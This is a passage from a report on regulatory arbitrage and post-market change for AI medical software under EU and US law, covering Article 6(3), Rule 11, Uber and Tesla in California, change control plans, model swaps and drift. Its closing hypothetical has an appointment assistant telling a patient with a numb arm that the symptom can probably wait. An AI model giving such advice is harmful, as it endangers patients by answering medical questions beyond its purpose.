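If the start-up used the 70-billion-parameter model, only the duties in the first column would normally apply, and neither state law would cover the model. If it switched to a model that a large developer had trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, that developer would have to produce much more evidence about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The start-up itself would still have to test the chatbot's advice on blood thinners.

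## How developers and industries obtain a lighter category

A start-up that cannot afford the device pathway for its stroke chatbot can redesign the chatbot, describe it differently, or join other companies in asking legislators to change the rules. Any of these can reduce the evidence it has to produce, but only a redesign can make the chatbot less dangerous, and some redesigns make it more dangerous.

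### Arbitrage and genuine redesign

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a product, its description or its place of sale to get lighter rules without a matching reduction in risk. The last condition matters because most ways of reaching a lighter category are lawful, and some are desirable. For example, UpDoc's maker kept the language model out of the insulin calculation, which limited the harm a conversational error could do and also made the app easier to clear. Legislators who tie evidence to risk want companies to make design choices like this.

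The stroke chatbot's maker could seek a lighter category with or without making the chatbot safer. Having the chatbot pass every question about medication to a nurse removes a possible source of dangerous advice, so a lighter category is justified. If the maker only deletes "for stroke patients" from its website and doesn't change the chatbot's answers, the risk stays the same. The maker could also remove the automatic alert about suicidal thoughts, which would lighten the category but make some patients less safe.

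Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened. The FDA's closing letter to WHOOP, for example, doesn't show how much of the company's change was wording. Logs of users' questions and the answers they get would be better evidence. If both stay the same after a change, the risk has probably not fallen.

### When a lighter category pays

A company gains from a lighter category when

S > p × F + L

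S is the amount the company saves on evidence. F is what it would lose if an authority or court rejected the category, including fines, a withdrawal from sale and the cost of the studies it would then have to run, and p is the probability of rejection. L is the income it gives up because it can make only weaker claims.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation. They cover the first three years of a stroke chatbot sold as a well-being app instead of a medical device.

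| Quantity | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Evidence cost saved (S) | €1.8 million |
| Probability that an authority rejects the category (p) | 10% |
| Cost to the company if that happens (F) | €3 million |
| Income lost through weaker claims (L) | €1.2 million |

The expected penalty of €0.3 million and the lost income total €1.5 million, so the company gains €0.3 million by choosing the lighter category. It would break even if the probability of rejection rose to 20%. But if hospitals would pay so much more for a certified device that the lost income reached €2 million, the lighter category would cost the company more than it saved, even with no enforcement.

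A start-up that wants hospital contracts may face more pressure to produce safety evidence from its customers than from regulators. This doesn't apply to a company whose product people will use anyway. OpenAI, for example, probably loses little by declaring ChatGPT Health unsuitable for diagnosis, since people were already asking ChatGPT about their symptoms.

The formula leaves out the value of launching a year or two earlier, which favours the lighter category. It also counts harm to patients only when a lawsuit or regulator makes the company pay for it.

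### Wording, modules, thresholds and places

Rewording a system's intended purpose is the easiest method, and the 2026 reform of the AI Act gives providers somewhat more scope to use it. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the provider determines whether that purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, so a provider might describe a safety component as a convenience feature. A separate test of whether the component's failure would endanger people limits this method.

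A company can also split a product into modules and gather evidence only for the ones that need it. Device law in both the United States and the EU allows this. It is often sensible, since an appointment calendar does not need a clinical study just because it comes with a medical chatbot. But it becomes a problem when the danger comes from how the modules work together. One module might extract drug names from a patient's message, another find the relevant guideline, and a third turn the result into a friendly sentence. Each task is modest, but together they produce advice to the patient on whether to take a tablet.

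Numerical thresholds, such as those for training compute, are easy to plan around because a developer can calculate in advance whether it will cross them. The same precision makes arbitrage hard to prove, since a developer may stop just below 10²⁵ operations either to avoid the duties for systemic risk or because it ran out of money.

Choosing a jurisdiction usually means choosing where to sell first. Moving a head office achieves little under the AI Act, because the Act also covers foreign providers that sell in the EU. A company has to give up European customers to escape it. Within the EU, a device maker can choose its notified body. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that there are 51 such bodies under the MDR and that their assessment practices diverge. A maker might pick the one it expects to require the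 least evidence, although price and waiting times are also ordinary reasons for the choice.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The AI Act lets some providers decide for themselves that they are exempt. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and systems for those uses are normally high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

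- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their health or behaviour from personal data, can never use the exemption. A stroke chatbot sold as a Class IIa device cannot use it either, because it is high-risk under a different paragraph. If a public insurer used AI to decide which stroke patients receive home care, software that files incoming doctors' letters would probably be exempt, but software that scores each patient's need would not, because it evaluates their health.

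No authority has to confirm the provider's conclusion before launch. The provider documents its assessment, registers the system in an EU database and gives the assessment to national authorities on request. The Commission originally wanted to abolish this registration, but legislators kept it because they considered it still crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They did reduce the information that providers must enter, which lowers filing costs but leaves researchers and journalists less to check.

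The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would limit developers' ability to obtain a lighter category by splitting a system into modules, because combined modules would count as one system. Suppose the insurer's supplier sells one module that extracts facts from letters, a second that compares them with the eligibility criteria and a third that ranks the patients. The supplier could describe the first two as preparatory. Under the draft guidelines, it would have to assess all three together, and the ranking would make the whole system high-risk.

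The rule is harder to apply if three companies each sell one module and the insurer connects them, because each seller can truthfully describe a small task. Responsibility may then pass to the insurer, which may not realise it. The European Commission explains in the same draft that an organisation can take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

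A provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For small companies the limit is the lower amount, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000. That fine is unlikely to deter the start-up if the evidence would cost several times as much, though an order to withdraw the product would do it far more harm.

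### Driver assistance in California

Car makers have argued with California about a similar boundary since 2016. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 under the SAE J3016 standard. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise it constantly. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions.

California's statute applies to technology that can drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". To test this technology on public roads, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. It must also report collisions and file an annual report on when the system disengaged or the driver had to take over. Level 2 systems are exempt from all these requirements.

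On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a permit, in Volvos it described as self-driving. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, argued that the cars needed constant monitoring by the person behind the wheel and so were not autonomous under the statute. He compared them to Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The DMV told Uber the same day to stop until it had the permit, which twenty other companies had already obtained. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took its test fleet to Arizona, which required no such permit.

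Levandowski's reading had some support in the statute's wording, because the cars could not yet drive safely without a monitor. But it would have exempted every company's prototypes from the permit requirement, since they all carry test drivers. The SAE standard avoids this problem by classifying a system according to what its designers intend the finished version to do. A prototype robotaxi is therefore Level 4 even while an employee sits ready to brake. This resembles the intended-purpose test in device law, and Uber's own publicity left little doubt about its intentions.

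The permit cost $150, so the fee was very unlikely to be the obstacle. Publicly reporting collisions and disengagements was probably a greater burden for a company competing with Google.

Uber obtained a California testing permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Arizona's rules were lighter than California's, but Uber was also entitled to test in California at the time, and California did not itself examine a company's software before granting a permit. A stricter category would have produced more public information about Uber's cars, but it is much less clear whether it would have prevented the crash.

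Tesla succeeded with a similar argument. From October 2020 it supplied customers with software that could steer through city streets, as part of a package called "Full Self-Driving". Its lawyers told the DMV that the feature was Level 2, and would remain so in its final release, because the driver had to supervise it. The DMV accepted this, so customers could use the software on California's roads without a testing permit, and Tesla did not have to report how often they took over. In early 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering.

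Tesla made bolder claims in public. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted full autonomy within the year, but a Tesla engineer told DMV officials in March 2021 that the prediction did not match "engineering reality", according to the department's note of the call. In terms of the incentive formula, Tesla gave up very little income by making a weaker claim to the regulator, because it still made the stronger one to its customers.

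In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of deceptive advertising, and that year the state legislature also banned names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think a Level 2 car is autonomous. In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV gave Tesla time to comply, and in February 2026 it dropped the proposed suspension because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and had added "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving product. Tesla went to court the same month to overturn the finding.

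The ruling did not change the software's category. When Tesla started a ride service in the San Francisco area in July 2025, it put an employee behind the wheel and used an ordinary permit for chauffeured transport. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic rule, but the driver of a Level 2 car still gets the ticket.

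Federal reporting depends less on the label. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as autonomous ones. In June 2025 it relaxed the rules, so manufacturers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a car was towed away. Through these reports and its own investigations, the agency can find risks that a system's category does not reflect. In April 2024, NHTSA linked Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

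Level 2 status does not protect a manufacturer from jury verdicts. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot and had reached for his phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. A single award of that size can exceed what a company saves over years by producing less safety evidence, but this one came six years after the crash, and few companies plan that far ahead when setting up a new product.

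### Moving a whole industry to another list

An industry can also ask legislators to move its products to another category. Such a change happens in public and applies to every competitor, so it is not arbitrage in the sense used above. It can still reduce the safety evidence required without reducing risk, and on a much larger scale.

Developers and industries seeking a lighter category under the AI Act mainly target Annex I, which lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. AI in products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, which originally covered mostly transport, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into each sector's own law.

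The 2026 reform moved machinery from Section A to Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must reflect the requirements for high-risk systems, including quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements must provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as the requirements they replace.

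The Commission proposed the same move for medical devices on 16 December 2025, as part of a wider reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023. Parliament then tried to make the change sooner through the Digital Omnibus, and Medical Device Network reports that a large majority voted for it on 26 March 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, did not accept the change, and the two institutions agreed on 7 May to leave medical devices in Section A, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*. The December proposal was still pending, and the law firm Taylor Wessing expected it to become the main forum for the question.

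Device makers say they want one assessment instead of two. Olbrechts (2026), writing for the trade association MedTech Europe in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, says a company with AI software for detecting cancer already has to prove clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR. He argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". He says requirements such as human oversight and data governance would remain, and notified bodies would assess them in their clinical context. The German manufacturers' association BVMed also wants the AI requirements written into the MDR's own safety annex.

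*Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of the device rules found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. About 90% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, and the European Commission argues that onerous rules may lead them to delay or withdraw products, which also harms patients.

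The argument about duplication is weaker than it looks because Section A already combines the two sets of requirements in one assessment, and the Commission can stop overlapping requirements from applying.

Critics mainly object to the gap between losing the old rules and getting new ones. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned in March, when Parliament was considering the move, that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give the label meaning. Replacement obligations would depend on later Commission acts and technical standards, and nothing guaranteed when these would arrive or what they would cover. The German Medical Association (2026) asks that any move wait until the replacement rules are in force. Olbrechts concedes that the transition carries risk and that not all notified bodies have the skills to assess AI.

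The wording of the proposal supports the critics. The Commission must adopt AI requirements for machinery by a fixed date, but for medical devices, according to Gleiss Lutz, it would only have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts further rules under the MDR. Legislators who wanted simpler procedures and equal protection could copy the machinery text, including the deadline.

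Germany's testing organisations object as well. In September their association, TÜV-Verband, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that medical devices could leave the AI Act as a side effect of the device reform. TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest, because several of its members are notified bodies that charge for these reviews. MedTech Europe represents the companies that pay for them, so neither group is neutral. The doctors' association has less money at stake, and its demand for a proper sequence is easier to meet than a demand to keep everything as it is.

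### Rule 11 and fewer outside reviews

The same proposal would rewrite Rule 11, which currently puts most medical software in Class IIa or above. Software that provides a clinical benefit and serves a purpose such as diagnosis, treatment or monitoring would start in Class I and move up only in listed situations. Gleiss Lutz doubts that the change would achieve its aim. The draft seems to put software in Class IIa even when it is used in "non-serious situations", which could leave Class I with little more software than it has now.

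If the new rule did work as described, it would reduce the evidence required under both medical device law and the AI Act. A chatbot that only monitors stroke patients' recovery might move to Class I and so avoid both notified body review and the AI Act's high-risk requirements, even if medical devices stayed in Section A. A chatbot that advises on blood thinners should remain in a higher class.

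Software that stayed in Class IIa or IIb would also face fewer checks. A notified body currently samples technical files across a maker's range. Under the European Commission proposal, it would examine the file of one representative device, which could stand for a group of products or the maker's entire portfolio. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, although notified bodies would still review them periodically. A company with twenty similar apps would save a good deal. But if those apps used different language models, they could fail in different ways, and the choice of representative device would be very important.

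Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. In *MDR-Reform*, the manufacturers' group Pharma Deutschland welcomed the text and put the possible savings at €3.3 billion a year. The TÜV-Verband criticised the text the same day for reducing independent testing and for exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests the committee kept at least part of the move to Section B. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final law, and the Council has already refused the move once this year.

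### How common arbitrage is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI developers choose a category to avoid evidence. The available studies measure neighbouring things.

In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in businesses under the draft AI Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not classify the remaining 40%. Legislators have changed the text since then, but when many cases are unclear, providers have many chances to choose the lighter category in good faith.

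New York City's law on hiring software is the closest test of self-assessment. Since 2023, employers there have had to publish a bias audit if they use software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions in hiring or promotion. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other 373 employers may have broken the law, judged themselves exempt or used no such software, and the researchers could not tell which. Enforcement has not helped much. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 in the same group.

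Chu and colleagues surveyed customised chatbots and found hundreds that presented themselves as medical experts without approval. Many of the makers were probably hobbyists who had never heard of device law and so could not have designed their chatbots to avoid a regulatory category.

Single cases are even weaker evidence of frequency. Uber, Tesla and WHOOP are well known because a regulator objected, so we can infer little from them about companies that nobody challenged or that accepted the heavier category without complaint. These cases also do not establish motive, since a firm may sincerely believe it chose the right category. A bad outcome after a favourable classification, such as the crash in Tempe, does not prove that more evidence would have prevented it.

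The EU database could provide better numbers once the rules for Annex III uses apply in December 2027, because every provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must register. Researchers could then count the claims and ask authorities how many in a random sample were upheld when checked.

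## When an approved system changes or moves to a new use

The evidence in a medical device's file covers one version of the software, used for one purpose in one kind of patient. Once the device is on sale, its developer may update it, the supplier of the underlying model may replace that model, users may adopt the device for something new, or the patients may come to differ from those in the original tests. US and EU law are strictest about a developer's deliberate changes and weaker on unplanned shifts in use or patient population.

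| Event | US device law | MDR | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the system | The maker needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The maker takes substantial changes to the notified body | The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification" |
| The supplier changes the model | The device maker must apply the same test | The device maker must apply the same test | The same test, plus a written agreement between provider and supplier |
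| Users adopt it for something new | Doctors may generally decide for themselves, but the maker needs authorisation to promote the use | Whoever changes the device's intended purpose takes on the manufacturer's duties | Whoever changes the purpose can become the provider |
| Performance drifts | The maker handles complaints and reports serious harm, but must test regularly only if the FDA requires it | The maker must collect and review data from use | The provider monitors performance, and the deployer watches for risks and reports them |

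For medical devices, the duties in the last column start in August 2028.

### Updates by the developer

In the United States, the maker of a device with 510(k) clearance decides whether an update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it decides the update could not, it records the change in its files and releases the update. The test is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs the FDA's agreement. The FDA advises makers to compare each new version with the last version the agency cleared, so that small updates do not add up to a product nobody has reviewed.

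The AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The provider then needs a new assessment, but under the EU's general guidance on product law it need not repeat tests on parts that the change does not affect.

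A provider can avoid later assessments by planning for more changes at the start. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) describes this as a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act expressly exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

The AI Act has no express rule for a series of small changes. If ten updates each lower a system's accuracy by half a percentage point, none may look substantial, but together they lower it by five points. Schnurr suggests a periodic check on accumulated updates, but argues that routine updates should stay outside the rule for substantial changes. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave input to the project behind his paper, would benefit from a narrow rule, but a periodic check would add to their work.

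Schnurr also asks how the law should treat a test in which a company gives some of its existing users a new version and compares the results. The company could call this research on a future product, but an authority could treat it as the release of a modified product, which might require a new assessment beforehand if the system is high-risk.

Developers of medical software have somewhat more guidance. The Medical Device Coordination Group has published a flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant software changes, and Schnurr recommends it as a model for the EU AI Act. But the group wrote it for older devices still sold under pre-MDR certificates, so the maker of a new chatbot can use it only by analogy. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

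### How a predetermined change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan lets a US device maker get permission for future changes when it applies to sell the device. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance covers all three routes to market: 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

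The FDA's earlier *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts of such a plan in detail. Suppose the stroke chatbot accepts spoken messages, and its maker wants it to better understand patients whose stroke has impaired their speech.

1. **Permitted changes.** The maker lists a small number of specific changes. Here it would retrain the speech component on new recordings from stroke patients. The plan also has to state how often updates will occur, whether software or staff will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
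2. **Test protocol.** The maker fixes the data, methods and pass marks in advance. It might require the new version to record drug names correctly in at least 95% of 1,000 recordings from patients whose speech it did not use for training, with no loss of accuracy for other patients. The protocol also covers how the maker will inform users, monitor the update and, where appropriate, reverse it.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how it will control the risks. Retraining might make the chatbot confuse two drugs with similar names, so the chatbot could read each name back to the patient for confirmation.

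Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can retrain the component, run the tests and release the update if it passes. The maker records the results but does not send them to the FDA for approval first, so the agency has reviewed the test methods without seeing how the update performed.

The maker has to follow the plan's method exactly. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard than the protocol specifies. The company needs a new submission even though the plan covered the change. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too.

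A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. This prevents changes that only the maker has tested from becoming the standard for other companies. The changed version can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

UpDoc, the insulin app, has an authorised plan for changes. Every change under the plan must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the maker can improve the app but cannot use the plan to let a language model choose the dose.

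The FDA says in its guidance that it has reviewed submissions with such plans, mostly for machine-learning devices, but it does not say how many, so uptake is hard to measure from that document.

### Why a plan cannot cover a new intended use

By statute, changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also expects most plans to leave the narrower "indications for use" unchanged, because it would have difficulty judging in advance whether the device would still be safe and effective after a change to them.

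This limit makes sense because a test protocol can replace a later review only if the FDA already knows what the device must do, who it is for, and which errors matter. If the stroke chatbot moved from explaining a treatment plan to recognising a second stroke, the maker would need different test cases, and a missed emergency would be the most serious error. The chatbot's accuracy in recording drug names would be almost no evidence of how well it could do the new task.

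Two more of the FDA's examples show which changes a plan allows. A company whose software helps doctors assess skin lesions may add new smartphones under its plan if their cameras meet the specification. It may not offer the software directly to patients, because their use of it creates risks that the plan does not address. Another company retrains software that sounds an alarm when intensive care patients become unstable, and finds that it can now predict instability before it starts. The software is no worse at its original task, but the company needs a new submission before it can advertise the new ability.

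### When the supplier changes the model

A start-up's chatbot may give different answers even though the start-up hasn't changed its code, because the supplier has updated the underlying model. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion document for its advisory committee, applies an existing principle to this problem. A maker that uses another company's software gives up control over its development but remains responsible for the safety of the device. The FDA added that changes to an underlying model could affect a device's intended use or introduce bias. At the time, it had not authorised any AI device that continues to learn in use.

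Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured such a change in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and accuracy on US medical licensing exam questions fell from about 87% to 82%. Both versions are now obsolete, and newer models usually score higher than the ones they replace. But a higher average score can hide new errors in a narrow task such as advice on blood thinners, so the device maker has to repeat its own tests.

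In the EU, the supplier's documentation and its written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system may help the maker learn of a change. But Schnurr finds that the AI Act largely does not specify how companies should notify each other of modifications. How much warning the start-up gets therefore depends mostly on its contract.

The change may also count as a substantial modification of the start-up's product. Schnurr gives the example of a recruitment tool whose accuracy changes significantly when the vendor swaps in a newer model. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends on whether the first one allowed for the swap. In the United States, a change control plan might cover a new model version. But none of the FDA's six hypothetical devices involves replacing a language model, so a maker should ask the agency before relying on such a plan.

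The stroke chatbot is safest if the start-up stays on one model version until it has tested the replacement. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the contract should allow enough time for those tests. Otherwise, the start-up may have to choose between using an untested model and switching off a service that patients rely on.

### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

A start-up can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, or training it further on selected data. The AI Act does not specify how much modification creates a new model with a new provider, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). But under the European Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

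The earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the start-up fine-tunes all the parameters on 100 million tokens of conversations about stroke, it uses

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is one fifty-thousandth of the amount that would make it a model provider. To reach that amount, it would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens, and far less text than that has been written about stroke.

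If the start-up cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission sets the line at one third of the general-purpose threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The start-up would cross that line at about 80 billion tokens. For a model with systemic risk, the line is one third of 10²⁵ operations. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the new training data.

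The criterion spares thousands of small companies from documenting models they did not build. But it is a poor guide to changes in medical behaviour, because a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more willing to recommend treatment, and a new instruction can do the same without any training. As the chatbot's maker, the start-up still has to account for these changes, but no regulator reviews them before release if it sells the chatbot as a well-being app.

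### Adoption for a new purpose

Off-label use means using an authorised device for a purpose its authorisation does not cover. US law generally lets doctors do this for their own patients, because Congress did not want the FDA to regulate medical practice. The maker may not promote the new use without authorisation. Off-label use can help patients for whom no authorised device exists, and the doctor's judgement and liability provide some protection. That protection is weaker for a chatbot that patients use at home, since a doctor may not know what they are asking it.

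Under Article 16 of the EU's MDR, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. A doctor's decision to use a device outside its intended purpose for one patient is mainly a matter for national law and professional liability. A hospital that gives the stroke chatbot to all its brain tumour patients comes much closer to changing the intended purpose.

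Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule. A deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

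The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help its successor. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, this help includes supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers therefore have a strong incentive to include that restriction in every contract, and a hospital that ignores it may take on a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

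Schnurr points out that the rules are inconsistent, because the separate duty to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. Such a supplier may therefore still have to give assistance when its product becomes a component of a high-risk system.

Article 25 is much easier to apply to a deliberate decision than to a use that develops gradually. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant. The human resources department first uses it to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates systematically. The company may at some point have become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system without anyone choosing that. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for becoming a provider would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, but a high one would exclude the changes that nobody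 reviewed. The European Commission said in May that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Such changes of use are common in medicine. Blease and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners for *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*. One in five used tools such as ChatGPT in clinical practice, and 28% of those users had asked for possible diagnoses. The exact figures are uncertain because the doctors reported their own behaviour and were not randomly sampled. Still, some doctors were using general-purpose products for diagnosis, and the products' legal category had not changed.

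### Drift when nobody changes the software

A system's performance can decline even if its software, model and purpose stay the same. When hospitals adopt new treatments, record data differently or admit different patients, the relationships the model learned from old records can become less reliable.

Davis and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built seven models that predicted kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals, then tested each on admissions from the following nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk, which a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed. The study tested research models on old records, so it does not show what happened to patients.

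Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and colleagues found that alerts rose by 43% in early 2020, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts were probably correct, because the remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because too many were false alarms.

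An evaluation at the same hospital shows that moving a model to a new setting can matter as much as the passage of time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) covered 38,455 pre-pandemic hospital stays. The model scored 0.63 at separating patients with sepsis from others, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, so it reflects the difference between the developer's evidence and local use rather than drift alone.

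Many hospitals do not make such comparisons. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models (Nong et al., 2025, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*). Among those users, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. A hospital could answer yes after a single evaluation, so the share that tests repeatedly may be lower.

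US law does little to require monitoring for drift. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require verification when a device's design changes after release, but generative AI can drift without a design change. The FDA can require monitoring for a particular type of device, and in its August discussion paper it considers accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring. Otherwise it relies largely on complaints and incident reports, which are poor at detecting drift because a doctor who sees one wrong prediction cannot tell that errors have become more frequent.

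The MDR is stricter, since it requires manufacturers to collect and review experience with their devices throughout the devices' lifetime. The AI Act will also require hospitals, as deployers, to monitor high-risk systems according to the provider's instructions, which determine how closely they have to look. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, they will have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

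Neither duty fits well when several products depend on each other. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital in which one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's manufacturer recalibrates it, as its authorised plan allows, and its accuracy improves. The alarm system has not been changed, but the scores it receives now have a different meaning, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Each manufacturer can meet its own duties without testing the combination, and the hospital, which connected the two systems, may not know that the first one changed.

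### An appointment assistant that answers symptom questions

All four events can affect one product. Suppose a company sells a hospital an assistant that is built on a general-purpose model and lets patients book and reschedule appointments. The FDA considers software unlikely to be a device if it is solely for administrative support of a health facility. In the EU, the assistant has no medical purpose, so the MDR does not apply, and the AI Act requires little beyond telling patients that they are talking to an AI.

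| Step | Duty that arises | Who could notice | Who is obliged to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient mentions a numb arm while moving an appointment, and the assistant replies that it can probably wait | None from a single answer | The company or hospital, from the logs | Nobody under device law |
| The supplier updates the model, which now discusses symptoms more readily | The supplier updates its documentation | The company, if it repeats its tests | Nobody has to test the medical answers |
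| Receptionists start telling patients to ask the assistant if a symptom is urgent | The hospital may have given the assistant a medical purpose | Hospital managers | Nobody, until someone recognises the change |
| The company advertises a "symptom check" | The company needs the device evidence for that use | The company and regulators | The company, before launch |
| A patient follows the advice and has a stroke at home | Incident reporting, if the assistant is legally a device | The patient's family and doctors | The company and hospital, if they realise that the duty applies |

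At the first step, the assistant has gone beyond its purpose, but neither the company nor the hospital has offered it for questions about symptoms. Marsfeldt and colleagues think only repeated answers of this kind might lead a regulator to reassess the product, and the regulator would first have to learn of them. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs only for high-risk systems, and that duty does not require anyone to read the logs.

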